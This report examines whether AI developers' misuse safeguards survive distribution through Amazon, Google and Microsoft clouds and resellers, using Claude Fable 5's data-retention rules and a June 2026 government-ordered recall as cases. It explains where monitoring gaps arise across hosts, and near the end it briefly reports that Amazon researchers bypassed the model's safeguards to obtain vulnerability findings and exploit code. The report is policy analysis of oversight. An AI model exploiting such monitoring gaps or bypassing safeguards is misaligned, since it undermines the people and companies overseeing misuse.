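# Can AI developers' safeguards survive distribution through cloud platforms and resellers?

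## How hosted AI models reach their users, and who runs each safeguard

AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train large models and sell access to them. Most customers never hold a copy of the model. They send it requests (prompts) over the internet and pay according to use. Developers also design safeguards, which are measures to prevent or detect misuse. Training makes the model decline some requests, separate software screens prompts and answers, and staff close the accounts of people who break the rules.

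Developers increasingly sell their models through other companies. The three big American cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out computing power and storage, and each now also offers other companies' models to its customers. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that an agreement with Google in October 2026 made OpenAI's models available to customers of all three. Amazon alone carries more than a hundred models, according to an executive interviewed in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026). Buyers like this arrangement because the cloud company already holds their data, and they have often committed a budget to it. Whether the developer's safeguards still work when a model is sold this way depends a good deal on who operates them.

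### What a host does

Hosting a model means running it on one's own computers for other people to use. The host needs the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers often host their own models, but Amazon hosts the models on Bedrock, the model service of its cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its software and Amazon copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, with one account per developer in each region. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see logs, prompts or answers.

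A host in that position can change what the developer built. Because it holds the weights, it could train the model further or load a different one. Because traffic passes through its systems, it could add instructions to a prompt, remove a screening step, or decide which records to keep. Amazon has placed some limits on its own staff. HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a post describing a chip-level restriction that stops Amazon's operators from reading prompts while the model runs. This protects customers' privacy but doesn't let the developer see what the host is running.

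A reseller is a company that sells access to a model it neither trained nor, usually, hosts. An authorised reseller has the developer's permission.

### Five layers of safeguard

Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's safeguards staff work with the people who train Claude on what it should decline, such as writing malicious code. The resulting refusal behavior is part of the model's weights, so it goes wherever they go, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken that behavior with further training.

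Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic runs several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. When one flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the answer. An operator can remove classifiers without changing the model's weights, and Anthropic sells one model both with and without them. When Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June 2026, AWS (2026) described Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of customers could use, as "the same model without those safety classifiers".

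Monitoring covers many requests together because some misuse looks innocent one message at a time. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then reviews the summaries for a whole account, which can reveal, for example, an automated influence campaign. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare them with outside reports.

Account controls determine who may open an account, how much they may use it, and when they lose it. The outermost layer is the contract, including the usage policy in which the developer lists what customers may not do.

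Under contractual enforcement, a customer agrees not to do something and risks losing access if caught doing it. Technical enforcement, such as a classifier, works whether or not the customer keeps that agreement. In practice, the two mix. Google, for instance, labels certain powerful models "Advanced AI", and a customer cannot enable one until someone with authority accepts a safety addendum on screen, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. This step ensures that the customer accepts the addendum, but it does not enforce compliance.

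A safeguard can also restrict one party technically while depending on a contract with another. A classifier on Bedrock blocks a customer's request regardless of what the customer promised. But the classifier runs on Amazon's machines, so Anthropic relies on Amazon to honour an agreement to keep it working. Remote attestation, in which a processor signs a report of which software it has loaded, is one attempt to replace that trust with evidence.

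### Six routes to the user

In the simplest route, the developer both runs and sells the model, so one company controls all five layers. Anthropic does this with Claude.ai and the Claude API, which other companies' programs use to call Claude.

On the next route, the developer still runs the service, but a cloud company bills the customer. Claude Platform on AWS works this way: AWS checks the customer's login and collects payment, while Anthropic operates the service, partly on machines outside Amazon's cloud. Google now has an equivalent, "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed)", which became generally available on October 22, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the model runs on Google's cloud, so Google supplies the computers and Anthropic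 operates the service, which is usually the role that matters for safeguards.

A cloud company can also run the model itself, as Amazon does on Bedrock. Google offers a service of this kind for Claude alongside the Anthropic-run one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google handles the data in the Google-run service and decides when to retire each model, on dates that can differ from Anthropic's.

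OpenAI's models reached Amazon Bedrock in 2026, after changes to the company's partnership with Microsoft allowed wider distribution. The GPT-5.6 models became generally available there on July 9, according to Amazon's records, and GPT-6 Astra followed on September 8, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Google opened an invitation-only preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 21, restricted to development and internal testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Fried reported that general availability would come "in the coming weeks", but no notice of it had appeared by early December. Digital Matters pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Google had said who operates the serving software day to day. Until one of them does, outsiders cannot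 tell which company would run the classifiers.

Many people use a model through another company's product, without dealing with the model's developer or host. Shopify's assistant for merchants, Sidekick, uses Claude through Google Cloud, which puts two companies between the merchant and Anthropic. Netlify, which runs websites for other businesses, is an authorised reseller. Its customers can use GPT-6 Astra without managing OpenAI access keys, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* (2026).

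Unauthorised services called relays resell access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by passing customers' requests through accounts that don't belong to those customers.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware host the model. According to Google Cloud's *OpenAI models*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on devices with 16 GB of memory. Many ordinary laptops have that much. On such a machine, the only safeguards left from OpenAI are the refusal training and the licence terms, and the owner can retrain the model without anyone else knowing. Amazon also hosts gpt-oss, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts the open-weight models from the rule under which Amazon stores suspicious traffic to OpenAI's other models. The reason seems to be that storing it would achieve little when a determined user could run the same model privately.

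### One request on three routes

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help breaking into a company's network. The request might go through Claude Platform on AWS, through Bedrock, or through an assistant that a software firm has built on Google-managed Claude. Assessing the safeguard at each layer of each route means asking who runs it, who could switch it off, and who would notice if they did. Who runs it varies a lot across layers and routes.

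| Layer | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock | Software firm's product on Google-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Anthropic trains and runs the model | Anthropic trains it, Amazon runs it | Anthropic trains it, Google runs it |
| Classifiers | Anthropic | Amazon, on its own machines | Google, plus any filters the firm adds |
| Monitoring | Anthropic | Amazon | Google and Anthropic, plus the firm if it keeps records |
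| Accounts | Amazon checks logins, Anthropic sets usage limits | Amazon | The firm for its users, Google for the firm |
| Contract terms | Amazon's and Anthropic's | Amazon's, which include Anthropic's | The firm's own for users; Google's and Anthropic's for the firm |

Refusal training is held in the model's weights, which only Anthropic can alter on Claude Platform on AWS. On the other two routes Amazon or Google could alter them, although both have strong commercial reasons to serve exactly what Anthropic delivered. To detect a change, Anthropic would have to send test requests as an ordinary customer might and compare the answers with those from its own copy. Customers may also be able to alter the weights, since Bedrock lets them train some models further on their own data. In another version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS mentioned automated tests that could fail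 such a training job if the new model's responses broke the developer's licence terms, so the host was checking the developer's safeguard on the developer's behalf.

Classifiers are easier to lose than refusal training because the model still works without them. If Anthropic's own classifiers stopped running on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic could see the number of blocked requests fall, but it cannot read the logs that would show the same drop on Bedrock. It is also not quite clear who maintains the Fable classifiers on Bedrock. They evidently come with the model, given how AWS distinguishes Fable from Mythos, and they must run inside Amazon's systems if the customer's data is to stay there. The software firm can also add its own filters. Anthropic offers product makers free moderation software, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*, but only on request.

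Monitoring is probably the safeguard most weakened by being split between companies. AWS stores Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what its classifiers flag, but it shares none of this with Anthropic. On Google Cloud, both Google and Anthropic search the stored traffic for abuse, and Anthropic makes sharing a condition of using Fable 5. If someone spread one abuse campaign across Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the Claude API, Anthropic could not see the Bedrock traffic and Amazon could see only that traffic, so each company might see too little to act on.

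A host can also agree to switch monitoring off. For its own ordinary models, Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a master agreement from the prompt logging that applies under its standard terms. For other companies' models, some developers allow zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts or answers after the model replies. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but an investigator who arrives a week later will find no prompts or answers unless the customer kept its own records. Anthropic advises customers of Google-managed Claude to keep them.

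Control over accounts shifts towards whoever is closest to the user. On Bedrock, Amazon writes to customers whose use looks suspicious and may suspend those who break the rules or do not reply. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon and Anthropic divide the job, and Anthropic keeps control of at least the usage limits. In the software firm's product, only the firm knows who typed the request. Anthropic suggests, but does not require, that product makers have people sign up, give each of them an ID and suspend repeat offenders. Passing the IDs on to Anthropic is also optional. If a firm ignored this advice, there would be no account control over anyone downstream, and Anthropic might see only that one customer was using the model heavily.

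The contract is the safeguard that changes least from route to route. Anthropic's commercial terms apply on Claude Platform on AWS and on Google-managed Claude. For Bedrock, ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause that makes each developer's conditions part of AWS's own terms. The paying customer is therefore bound in all three cases by the promise not to attack other people's networks. On Bedrock, however, Amazon has to detect a breach before the customer can be penalized. The person using the software firm's assistant may have agreed only to the firm's own terms. If the firm does not act against a user who breaks the rules, Anthropic's remaining sanction is to cut off the firm, which also cuts off all its honest users.

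## Misuse monitoring for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to make one of these layers, monitoring, work the same way wherever it sold its most capable models. From June 9, when Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out, anyone using either model had to agree to have their prompts and the model's answers stored for 30 days. The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models, which, according to its *Covered Models*, are substantially more capable than earlier models and carry more risk if misused. It applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds.

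Most Claude users noticed no difference under the rule, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its own apps. The rule affected organizations that had zero data retention, whether directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have implemented it differently, and Amazon has already changed its approach once.

### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of records

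Anthropic wanted the records so it could catch misuse that is hard to recognize from a single message. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get through. It also names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Anthropic later added in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen came through business customers' stolen logins. Each of a thief's requests can look normal for that customer, so the thief can be detected only by a change in the overall pattern.

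Software that looks for such patterns has to compare new requests with older ones, which is a good reason to keep records but doesn't settle how long to keep them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic had asked for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that detection needs 30 days specifically. A patient spy could spread requests over more than 30 days, while repeated attempts to get past a classifier would probably show up within hours.

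By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the records it holds itself. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each time the system makes a log entry that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

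### How Bedrock's rules changed

Amazon Bedrock's misuse monitoring had to change a lot. In April 2026, AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated. Classifiers scored prompts and answers by type of harm, and AWS looked for recurring problems in the scores. Bedrock therefore already had some monitoring across requests, but AWS did not store the text and nobody read it. A model's developer could receive at most anonymized statistics.

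For the new models, that ended on June 9. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to choose the provider_data_share setting, which allowed AWS to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and share them with Anthropic. The terms included human review. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic told Bedrock customers on its help page that the retained data would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both statements could be true if the records were stored on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there, but it complained that neither company had given a clear written answer.

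Within three months, AWS replaced this arrangement with the current setting, aws_review, under which AWS keeps and reviews the traffic itself.

AWS's new terms took effect between August 21 and September 1, although AWS may have stopped sending data before it changed the wording. On July 31, AWS's technical reference page *PutAccountDataRetention* did not list aws_review among the settings a customer could choose. ConductAtlas's *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS's service terms still had a sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic on August 21, and that AWS had removed it by September 2. On September 1, AWS announced Claude Fable 5.1 with aws_review as the required setting. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, switched its own account from the old setting to the new one that same day, as its *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)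 shows. According to ConductAtlas's own summary, customers must still opt in to have their content sent to Anthropic, but AWS's documentation contradicts this.

The old setting still exists, but AWS now describes it as a permission AWS does not use. It is unclear how much traffic reached Anthropic over the summer. The models were on sale for only about nine weeks of that period, because a US export-control order took them off the market from June 12 to July 1.

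### A contract term that software enforces

The June version of AWS's *Data retention* explains how Bedrock enforces retention settings automatically. Each model has a list of allowed retention settings, and each account or project has its own setting. For each request, Bedrock looks first at the project's setting, then at the account's, and finally at the model's default. If the result is not on the model's list, Bedrock shows the model as unavailable and rejects the request. At launch, Fable 5's list contained only provider_data_share.

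AWS later ranked the settings from zero retention to sharing with the developer, so that a customer who had accepted a broader setting also satisfied a narrower one. Customers who had agreed in June to share data with Anthropic could therefore keep using Fable 5 in September without doing anything.

Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a July 1 test that triggered the block. A request sent through Amazon's Virginia region succeeded, but one from the same account through Tokyo failed with a message that the "default" retention mode was not available for this model. The tester could not explain the failure at the time. AWS has since clarified that the retention setting applies separately in each region, so the account had probably accepted retention in Virginia but not in Tokyo.

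This gives Anthropic more assurance than a contract clause would, because a customer cannot ignore the condition. But the software checks only whether the customer has met it, not whether AWS's systems then analyze the records or whether anyone at Amazon reviews what those systems flag. Anthropic depends on its agreement with Amazon for that. If Amazon's reviewers fell months behind, customers' requests would still go through.

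Securosis objected that a single command could switch a whole account to data sharing, possibly before the customer's security team had heard of the feature. AWS offers a company-wide policy that forbids any setting except zero retention, but according to Securosis, AWS had not published the instructions when the model went on sale. Google is stricter about who can consent, because its safety addendum covers one project at a time and administrators can withhold the permission needed to accept it.

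### The customers' objections

Bedrock's earlier assurance that developers never saw customers' data got it through legal review and security questionnaires at many companies, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Sharing that data made Anthropic a sub-processor, the term in data-protection law for a further company that handles personal data on a supplier's behalf. Customers would have to amend agreements, update the lists of sub-processors they give their own clients, and reconsider their legal basis for each use.

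Some could not do this. One commenter quoted by InfoQ worked with health data, which US law lets a company share only under a special agreement, and the commenter's employer had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the new terms a deal breaker. Microsoft, which also sells Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays a Reuters report based on The Verge.

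Another worry was the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Securosis raised this about Anthropic, but it also applies to Amazon, which is American too. Bedrock's customers had been protected because nobody stored their prompts, and moving the records from Anthropic to Amazon does not restore that protection.

The objections about training are weaker. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and one InfoQ commenter also distinguished safety review from training. This assurance doesn't help a law firm that must keep outsiders from reading a client's papers for any purpose. Most large customers seem to have accepted the case for monitoring but objected to outsiders doing it. Banks already monitor their own employees for signs of wrongdoing, using staff who are cleared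 to read confidential material.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, the day Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic announced a way to monitor these customers without holding their data. It had worked on the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. A customer can keep the records of its traffic in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or logins that may be stolen. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. A Wells Fargo executive described the arrangement as the bank keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

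This answers the confidentiality objection about as well as any monitoring could. It also gives the customer a good deal of work because, as Help Net Security noted, someone there has to staff the alert queue. The customer is well placed to deal with a stolen login, since it can ask the employee concerned and cancel the login within minutes. It is much less clear what happens if the customer itself misuses the model or ignores the alerts. Anthropic's announcement describes no step at which Anthropic would find out. Anthropic has also not disclosed how long the rolling window is.

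The full system had not reached Bedrock's customers by November 4, when AWS still described customer-held keys and storage as planned features. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout with a goal of broad availability in the fall, so some customers on other platforms may already have the full system.

Until December 31, 2026, AWS lets eligible Bedrock customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and its September announcement limits this to internal use. If, as Anthropic argues, the most sophisticated misuse is visible only in stored traffic, nobody can detect it in these accounts for about four months. These customers are mostly large, regulated organizations that are unlikely to attack anyone, but criminals had been stealing logins from business customers like them. When the exemption ends, AWS will go back to keeping all of their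 traffic for up to 30 days, in the customers' own storage if that is ready.

The same basic rule covers Claude Fable 5.2, the newest version. The November 23 copy of AWS's *Data retention* lists it with Fable 5 and 5.1 as a model that requires aws_review. AWS's current wording also allows eligible customers zero retention for all Claude models that otherwise require retention, which would include 5.2. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility and that they should contact Anthropic, but by late November it told them to ask AWS.

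### Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud stores every prompt and response for all versions of Fable for up to 30 days. In August, it named only itself as running automated investigations on this traffic, but by November 23 it named "Google and Model Providers". Google therefore began to describe a more active role for developers in the same months that Anthropic lost its access to Bedrock traffic. The explicit requirement to share data with Anthropic covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it is unclear from Google's page whether it also applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

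Anthropic keeps the most control in Microsoft's service, Foundry. Customers can choose between a version hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud and one hosted by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor even when the model runs in Azure. A customer with zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use a covered model. InfoQ (2026) reported that automated safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's staff, so some data may leave Azure. It also quoted a Reddit post in which a consultant said that a large Dutch bank bars Claude on Foundry for this reason.

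| Model and service | What the host or developer stores by default | Whose staff may read flagged text | Does the developer have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | Amazon's | No |
| Fable on Google Cloud (Google managed) | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google's | Yes, for abuse monitoring |
| Fable on Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic's | Yes, it runs the service |
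| OpenAI's main models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks | No |
| OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google's | Yes, through automated tools |

Google applies lighter rules to its own models. For most of them, it logs prompts only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and can then keep them for up to 90 days. Under a special rule for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version with looser limits on security work, the logs stay inside the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days, and Google's software analyzes usage patterns. Google's staff are not allowed to read the logs of customers that have a master agreement. This arrangement is close to what Anthropic has promised its business customers, and Google already lists it as in force.

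### OpenAI's models and Private Safety Processing

For OpenAI's models, Bedrock keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask for zero retention. This rule gives customers more privacy than the one for Fable, and it would still catch some kinds of repeated misuse, because someone who keeps testing a classifier will probably trigger it many times and leave records. But a campaign of innocent-looking steps might trigger nothing, leaving AWS with no records to compare. Google Cloud keeps a complete record for the same OpenAI model for up to 30 days, so the host's rules can matter as much as the developer's.

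On August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI previewed its own answer to the conflict between monitoring and privacy, a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention rule. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI conceded Anthropic's main point, that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. It also acknowledged that its existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction alone.

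The system works on stored content that OpenAI's staff cannot read. The content either stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or sits on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks run across related interactions. When they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can then act, for instance by restricting the account. A customer who thinks the system made a mistake can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

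By November 23, OpenAI listed the system as an option in its documentation for customers of its own API. It also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after giving written notice, so customers have less certainty than the phrase "zero data retention" suggests. In one variant, OpenAI then stores the content in encrypted form, and people may read it only if the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI's staff may read what the classifiers flag.

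Customers of such systems must also trust that the software doing the checking is what the developer says it is. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because new code could in principle send OpenAI more data than the old code did. Appeals are difficult because OpenAI has to judge a case it cannot see unless the customer reveals it.

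### Whether blocked requests get the same treatment

Fable 5's first safeguard is its classifiers, and retention is the second. When the classifiers block a request about a topic such as hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, is supposed to answer instead. AWS described this fallback in its launch post for Bedrock, and on June 30 its security chief repeated in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the switch is automatic.

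In the one public test of this fallback on Bedrock, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 was not automatically passed to Opus 4.8. Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the request, sent on June 10, returned an empty answer with a note that a filter had stopped it, and was not charged. This is probably because the customer's program had to send the request again, as AWS's June documentation suggests by referring to a customer redeeming a "fallback credit" on Opus 4.8. The test covered only one of the ways to call Bedrock, and AWS may have changed the behavior since.

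The difference matters little for safety, because the classifier blocked the request and an empty answer gives an attacker nothing. It matters more for monitoring. When Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation, its own data rules apply, and AWS does not store its responses. Bedrock therefore keeps the request that triggered the classifier but not the exchange that follows, which an investigator would probably want to read. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for Google Cloud or Foundry. Anthropic runs the model on Foundry, so the classifiers there should behave as they do in Anthropic's own service. For Google-managed Claude, outsiders have to rely on the companies' assurances that they do.

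### How much of the monitoring survived

Bedrock customers are under closer watch than they were in April 2026. AWS used to store nothing, but it now stores every exchange with Fable for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. The same minimum requirement applies to Google and Microsoft customers. Anthropic secured this condition on all three companies' services, and it stayed in place on Bedrock after data sharing ended. Amazon may even investigate misuse better in some cases, since it can compare a customer's prompts with the account's payments and other activity on its cloud.

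Anthropic can now see less of the misuse of Claude, although it knows the most about how people misuse the model. If it discovers a new kind of attack on its own service, it cannot search Bedrock's records for earlier examples and depends on Amazon to do so. The April version of AWS's abuse-detection page said AWS might send developers anonymized statistics from the classifiers. The November 4 version omits that sentence, which may mean that AWS has stopped doing so or may just reflect a shorter text. As before, no company can see a campaign that runs across several clouds.

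The pessimistic reading is more convincing, because Anthropic asked for retention in order to connect events across accounts. Each host now has the records to do that within its own cloud, but the hosts' published rules do not require them to connect their findings with anyone else's. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the companies have explained what the records are for but not how many cases the records have exposed.

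Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could worsen the division or partly repair it. The records would be scattered across hundreds of customers' storage accounts, but Anthropic would run the same detection software over them on every cloud. If that software sent Anthropic even just the type and severity of each alert, as OpenAI's system does for OpenAI, Anthropic could notice the same activity at a bank on Amazon's cloud and a retailer on Google's without reading either company's data. In the design Anthropic has announced, each company receives its own alerts and has no reason to know about the other's.

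## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 from every cloud in June 2026

Three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Customers everywhere lost access for almost three weeks, including those who used the model through other companies' clouds. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led a developer to suspend general access to a model. The order tested whether a developer can recall a model that other companies host.

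### How the recall reached each cloud

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It came from the Commerce Department, which administers most US export controls, and required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced at 8:50 pm that it had suspended both models on its own services, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted a notice at 9:26 pm, about four hours after the order, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

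The times for the other clouds are less exact. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a log of changes to Google's AI service, records the launch on June 9 but neither the suspension nor the return. Google Cloud told customers in a forum post around June 30 that the model would "also be returning soon", which confirms that they had lost it. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft made Claude generally available on Foundry on June 29, while Fable 5 was still missing.

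The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored access on its own services on July 1 and promised to re-enable the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". Access returned quickly on Bedrock, where Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 at 2:50 am Eastern time on July 1. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026).

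| Service | Suspension (Eastern time) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Notice at 8:50 pm, June 12 | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26 pm, June 12 | By 2:50 am, July 1 |
| Google Cloud | No dated notice; still off on June 30 | Soon after Anthropic's own services |
| Microsoft Foundry | No dated notice; still off on June 30 | Soon after Anthropic's own services |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |

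Some websites wrongly dated the return to mid-June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) withdrew the publisher's earlier report of a return around June 18. Status pages may have added to the confusion. Netlify, the authorised reseller, marked its Fable 5 incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before Anthropic restored the model.

### What the recall depended on

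Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on its own services, but it had to ask Amazon to do so on Bedrock, because Anthropic has no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs the model. Amazon complied quickly. The request carried out a government order, so refusing would have risked a dispute with Washington. A developer would have more difficulty withdrawing a profitable model on its own judgement, over a host's objections. Its contract with the host would then matter a great deal, and Anthropic and Amazon have not published theirs.

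Companies further down the chain had less choice. Netlify and Vercel run gateways, which pass customers' requests on to many models. Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended the model for all users. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify reported at 4:25 am on June 13 that requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended access. A gateway that holds no copy of the weights cannot keep serving a model after its supplier stops. Anthropic therefore needed cooperation only from the companies that ran the model, however many others resold it.

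This makes revocation one of the easiest safeguards to carry through a chain of sellers. Unlike Amazon's review of stored traffic, it is also easy to check from outside, because any customer can send a request and see whether it fails.

But revoking access doesn't remove the weights. AWS did not mention deleting its copies. When Classmethod tested the model on July 1, Bedrock listed it as active in five regions, up from two on June 10. AWS had probably kept the weights and may have prepared the extra regions during the suspension. Customers' failed requests would not have shown whether Amazon was still running the model internally, so Anthropic had to trust Amazon on that point.

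Revocation also could not recover the answers and code that people had obtained from Fable 5 in its first three days, although the 30-day retention rule gave investigators some records to search. The recall cut off every customer, including security teams that were using the models to find and fix flaws, whereas copy-protection systems can revoke the keys of a single compromised disc player. Customers could still switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect.

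### An order about foreign nationals

Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a billing record can suggest where someone is, but the order applied to foreign citizens wherever they were, including a Canadian working in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A rule based on users' citizenship is harder to apply when a model is sold through other companies, because a host like Amazon may know only which company holds the account. To apply the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed each company in the chain to check its users' citizenship and pass on the result.

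With more time, some of this might have been possible. Anthropic had said only that it could not selectively block foreign users on short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Banks routinely check customers' identity documents, and Anthropic could presumably do the same for its direct customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised both developers and their customers to consider internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. To do this, a software firm with thousands of users would have to collect sensitive documents just to offer a writing assistant or a coding tool.

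On June 26, in a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the licence requirement for Mythos 5 more workable by exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then needed to know only which organization it was supplying, which was easy because Mythos 5 had always had a small, approved group of customers. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

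A list of organizations is much easier to enforce across several clouds than a rule about individuals, because each host already has a contract and a billing record for each customer. The list still relies on each organization to control who uses its account. When a model is on general sale, a rule about who can use it will tend to become a ban on everyone or go unenforced, unless someone in the distribution chain checks identities.

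### The bypass Amazon found

A finding by Amazon, one of Fable 5's distributors, prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, said a US company took its concerns to senior officials before Commerce acted. A distributor with strong security researchers can therefore help test a developer's safeguards, but the developer may lose control of what happens to the findings.

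Anthropic complied with the order but disputed how serious the bypass was. In its own tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers nothing that depended on Fable 5's greater abilities. It warned that applying a similar standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can make a model resist every bypass.

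The comparison with weaker models is persuasive if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in the result. Its account also became slightly less reassuring between June 12, when it described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and June 30, when it first mentioned the exploit code. However, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

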